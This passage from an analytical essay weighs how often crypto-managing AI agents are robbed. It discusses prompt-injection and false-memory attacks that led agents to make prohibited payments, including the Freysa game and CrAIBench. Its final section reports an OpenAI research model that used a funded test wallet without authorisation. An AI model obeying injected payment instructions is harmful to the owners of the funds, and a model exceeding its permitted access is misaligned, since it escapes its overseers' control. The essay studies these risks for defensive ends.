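The agents lost a hundredth as much money, but their loss rate was ten times as high. If the attacks were equally good, the agents also resisted them far better.

Even the amount that real agents hold is hard to find. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) studied ten prominent projects that use AI for crypto investment, but could give the assets under management for only five. Those five managed about $7.1 million in total in November 2025, 97% of it in one project, Giza.

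The balances also change quickly. Patlan and colleagues put Truth Terminal's portfolio at $37.5 million, and less than a year later Yu and colleagues put its balance at $17,485, though the two studies may not have counted the same assets. Yu and colleagues put AIXBT's balance at $3,393. The March 2025 theft was about 31 times that amount, so this balance can't show what share of its holdings AIXBT lost.

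It's also unclear which wallets to include in the calculation. Only three of the ten projects actively traded with pooled money. Even when wallet addresses were public, Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the software had started a trade or a person had signed it by hand.

Counting registered agents doesn't solve the problem. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing agents on a blockchain, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) classes only 0.9% of the registrations it studied as genuine. Nearly all the rest were empty placeholders or copies of a template that their owners rarely revisited. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) records the identities, transfers and reputations of 10,000 registered agents. A researcher would still need to find out which ones work, what they hold and whether anybody has robbed them.

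Freysa is the exception, because we know roughly how much the agent held, for how long, and how many messages it took to win. But the game paid people to attack the agent, so the result doesn't apply to one that pays invoices without publicity.

The figures for people and ordinary software have gaps too. Nobody knows how many fraudulent emails Humanity's staff had ignored before one worked. A few huge thefts also dominate the totals. Fortune (2025) reports that three hacks made up more than two-thirds of the money stolen in 2025, and that the $1.4 billion stolen from the exchange Bybit was about 40% of the total. Excluding the Bybit theft would make the year's record for people and ordinary software look much better, even though the others protected their money no better.

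### How the record is biased

Small balances probably make agents look safer than they are. A skilled thief has little reason to spend weeks on a wallet holding $3,000 when an exchange holds hundreds of millions. Statistics also leave out small losses. Halborn's list for May 2026 covers only hacks above $1 million, so it omits Grok's loss. It also omits the breach of 14 Bankr wallets.

Unreported losses have the same effect. An operator who wants people to buy the agent's token has a reason to keep quiet about a theft, and one who gave an agent $50 to experiment with may not bother to report losing it. Ordinary users underreport too, so we can't tell which group's record is less complete.

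Publicity for odd cases probably makes agents look worse. News outlets around the world covered a chatbot that gave away tokens because of Morse code, although most estimates put the loss under $200,000. Fortune cites 158,000 compromises of personal wallets in 2025, and very few of those can have had their own article. Reporters may also blame the model too readily when an agent loses money, as some did with AIXBT.

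We can't calculate how far these biases cancel out, so the number of news stories about robbed agents and the small share of stolen money that agents account for are both poor guides to how often agents are robbed.

### Are language models unfit to authorise payments?

Few people who work on wallets defend this view in its full form. The ElizaOS team came fairly close when it told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight, but that claim is about choosing investments, and an agent that trades terribly could still pay the right invoice. Delaroche holds a milder version of this view, preferring that the agent draft a transaction and a person sign it.

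The best evidence that AI agents are worse at keeping crypto is that models have made payments their instructions clearly prohibited. Freysa paid out despite a very explicit rule against it. In CrAIBench, attacks using false memories often succeeded even when the prompt told the model to ask for confirmation. An ordinary program that checks an address against a list gives the same result however someone describes the list.

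But if being easy to deceive makes a model unfit to make payments, it also rules out the many people who authorise payments or hand over access after reading persuasive lies. Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reports that observers suspected social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people, in the theft from the trading project Drift. According to The Block, Blockaid found that attackers who approached people through LinkedIn and then compromised multisignature keys committed two of the four largest thefts of the half-year.

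People have some advantages over agents. They can phone the illustrator when an invoice looks strange, and they are likely to get suspicious after the hundredth odd message. A message that fools one model may also fool every agent that uses it, whereas Humanity's attacker had to deceive a particular director. But a model doesn't get tired after checking 200 invoices.

A fair test would give people and agents the same tampered invoices and count the bad payments each group made. Until somebody runs that test, the evidence supports the narrower claim that a model's judgment shouldn't be the only protection for the money. It doesn't show that a person's judgment would be enough.

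### Were these ordinary permission errors?

Blockaid blames the JaredFromSubway theft on automated software that gave lasting permissions to contracts nobody had vetted. BlockSec, writing about the same theft, recommends allowlists, checks after each trade and the removal of leftover permissions. Their argument also applies to the agent cases, though neither company is writing about language models. Bankr's developer similarly traced the Grok theft to a rule missing from the rewritten software.

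Strong evidence supports this view. Most of the failures in the table above involved no language model, and an enforced list of approved recipients would have stopped the main agent losses. The Grok theft is an especially good example because neither model had to malfunction.

However, Blockaid sells a product that enforces such rules, and it slightly overstates what the product would have done. It says the product would have stopped the trading bot before it granted the first lasting permission, because Blockaid had flagged the attacker's contracts. But Blockaid also says it flagged them "as the attack was unfolding", and a warning can't block permissions the bot has already granted. A strict allowlist would have worked without any warning, though it would also have kept the bot out of the unfamiliar markets where it looked for profits. Checking for leftover permissions after each trade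 would have been less restrictive.

Calling the agent losses ordinary errors also leaves out that language models make those errors easier to commit. Bankr's rule about who could give orders failed because Grok repeats strangers' words in public. A developer has to anticipate many more such situations when part of the system can read and produce any text.

Permissions also offer limited protection when an agent must pay new people. If Mara asks her agent to find and hire an illustrator, it can't rely on a fixed list of recipients. She can cap the payment, but something still has to judge whether a stranger is the right person to pay, and a deceived model can choose the wrong one.

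### Will better models shrink the problem?

It's hard to find anyone who argues this directly about wallets. The Decoder comes close by suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the idea as an objection worth answering.

AI models have quickly become better at resisting attacks in tests. In Anthropic's coding test, attacks succeeded about one-twelfth as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. If payment agents improve that much, many of the simple tricks in this history should stop working, and attackers will need more skill or more attempts.

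A lower success rate may not mean fewer thefts, though. Blockaid estimates that the number of deployed agents is growing roughly tenfold a year. If each agent faced as many attacks as before, tenfold growth would offset most of a twelvefold drop in the success rate, and successful attacks would fall by only about a sixth. This calculation is crude, since nobody has shown that either figure applies to wallets. Blockaid, which has a commercial interest in this forecast too, expected several AI agent incidents in the second half of 2026, mainly through prompt injection.

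Better models also can't prevent thefts that bypass the model. The more likely explanation of the AIXBT theft is that the intruder wrote the payment commands, so the model had no chance to refuse them. A better model wouldn't stop a thief who had copied the wallet's key either.

### When nobody attacks the agent

An agent may also misuse money without any outsider deceiving it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 report that a research model had used a funded test wallet without authorisation, although the tokens had little real value.

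There is no loss rate for this risk either. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* notes that OpenAI did not intend its earlier disclosures of misbehaviour to show how often it happens. People pose a similar risk. Halborn describes a $7.3 million theft from DxSale, a token-locking service, as a suspected inside job.

This kind of misconduct requires different safeguards than the thefts do. A cap on Mara's wallet limits what her agent can do with her money, whatever its reasons, but it doesn't protect the owner of another wallet that the agent finds. To protect other people, the operator also has to restrict which credentials and networks the agent can reach.
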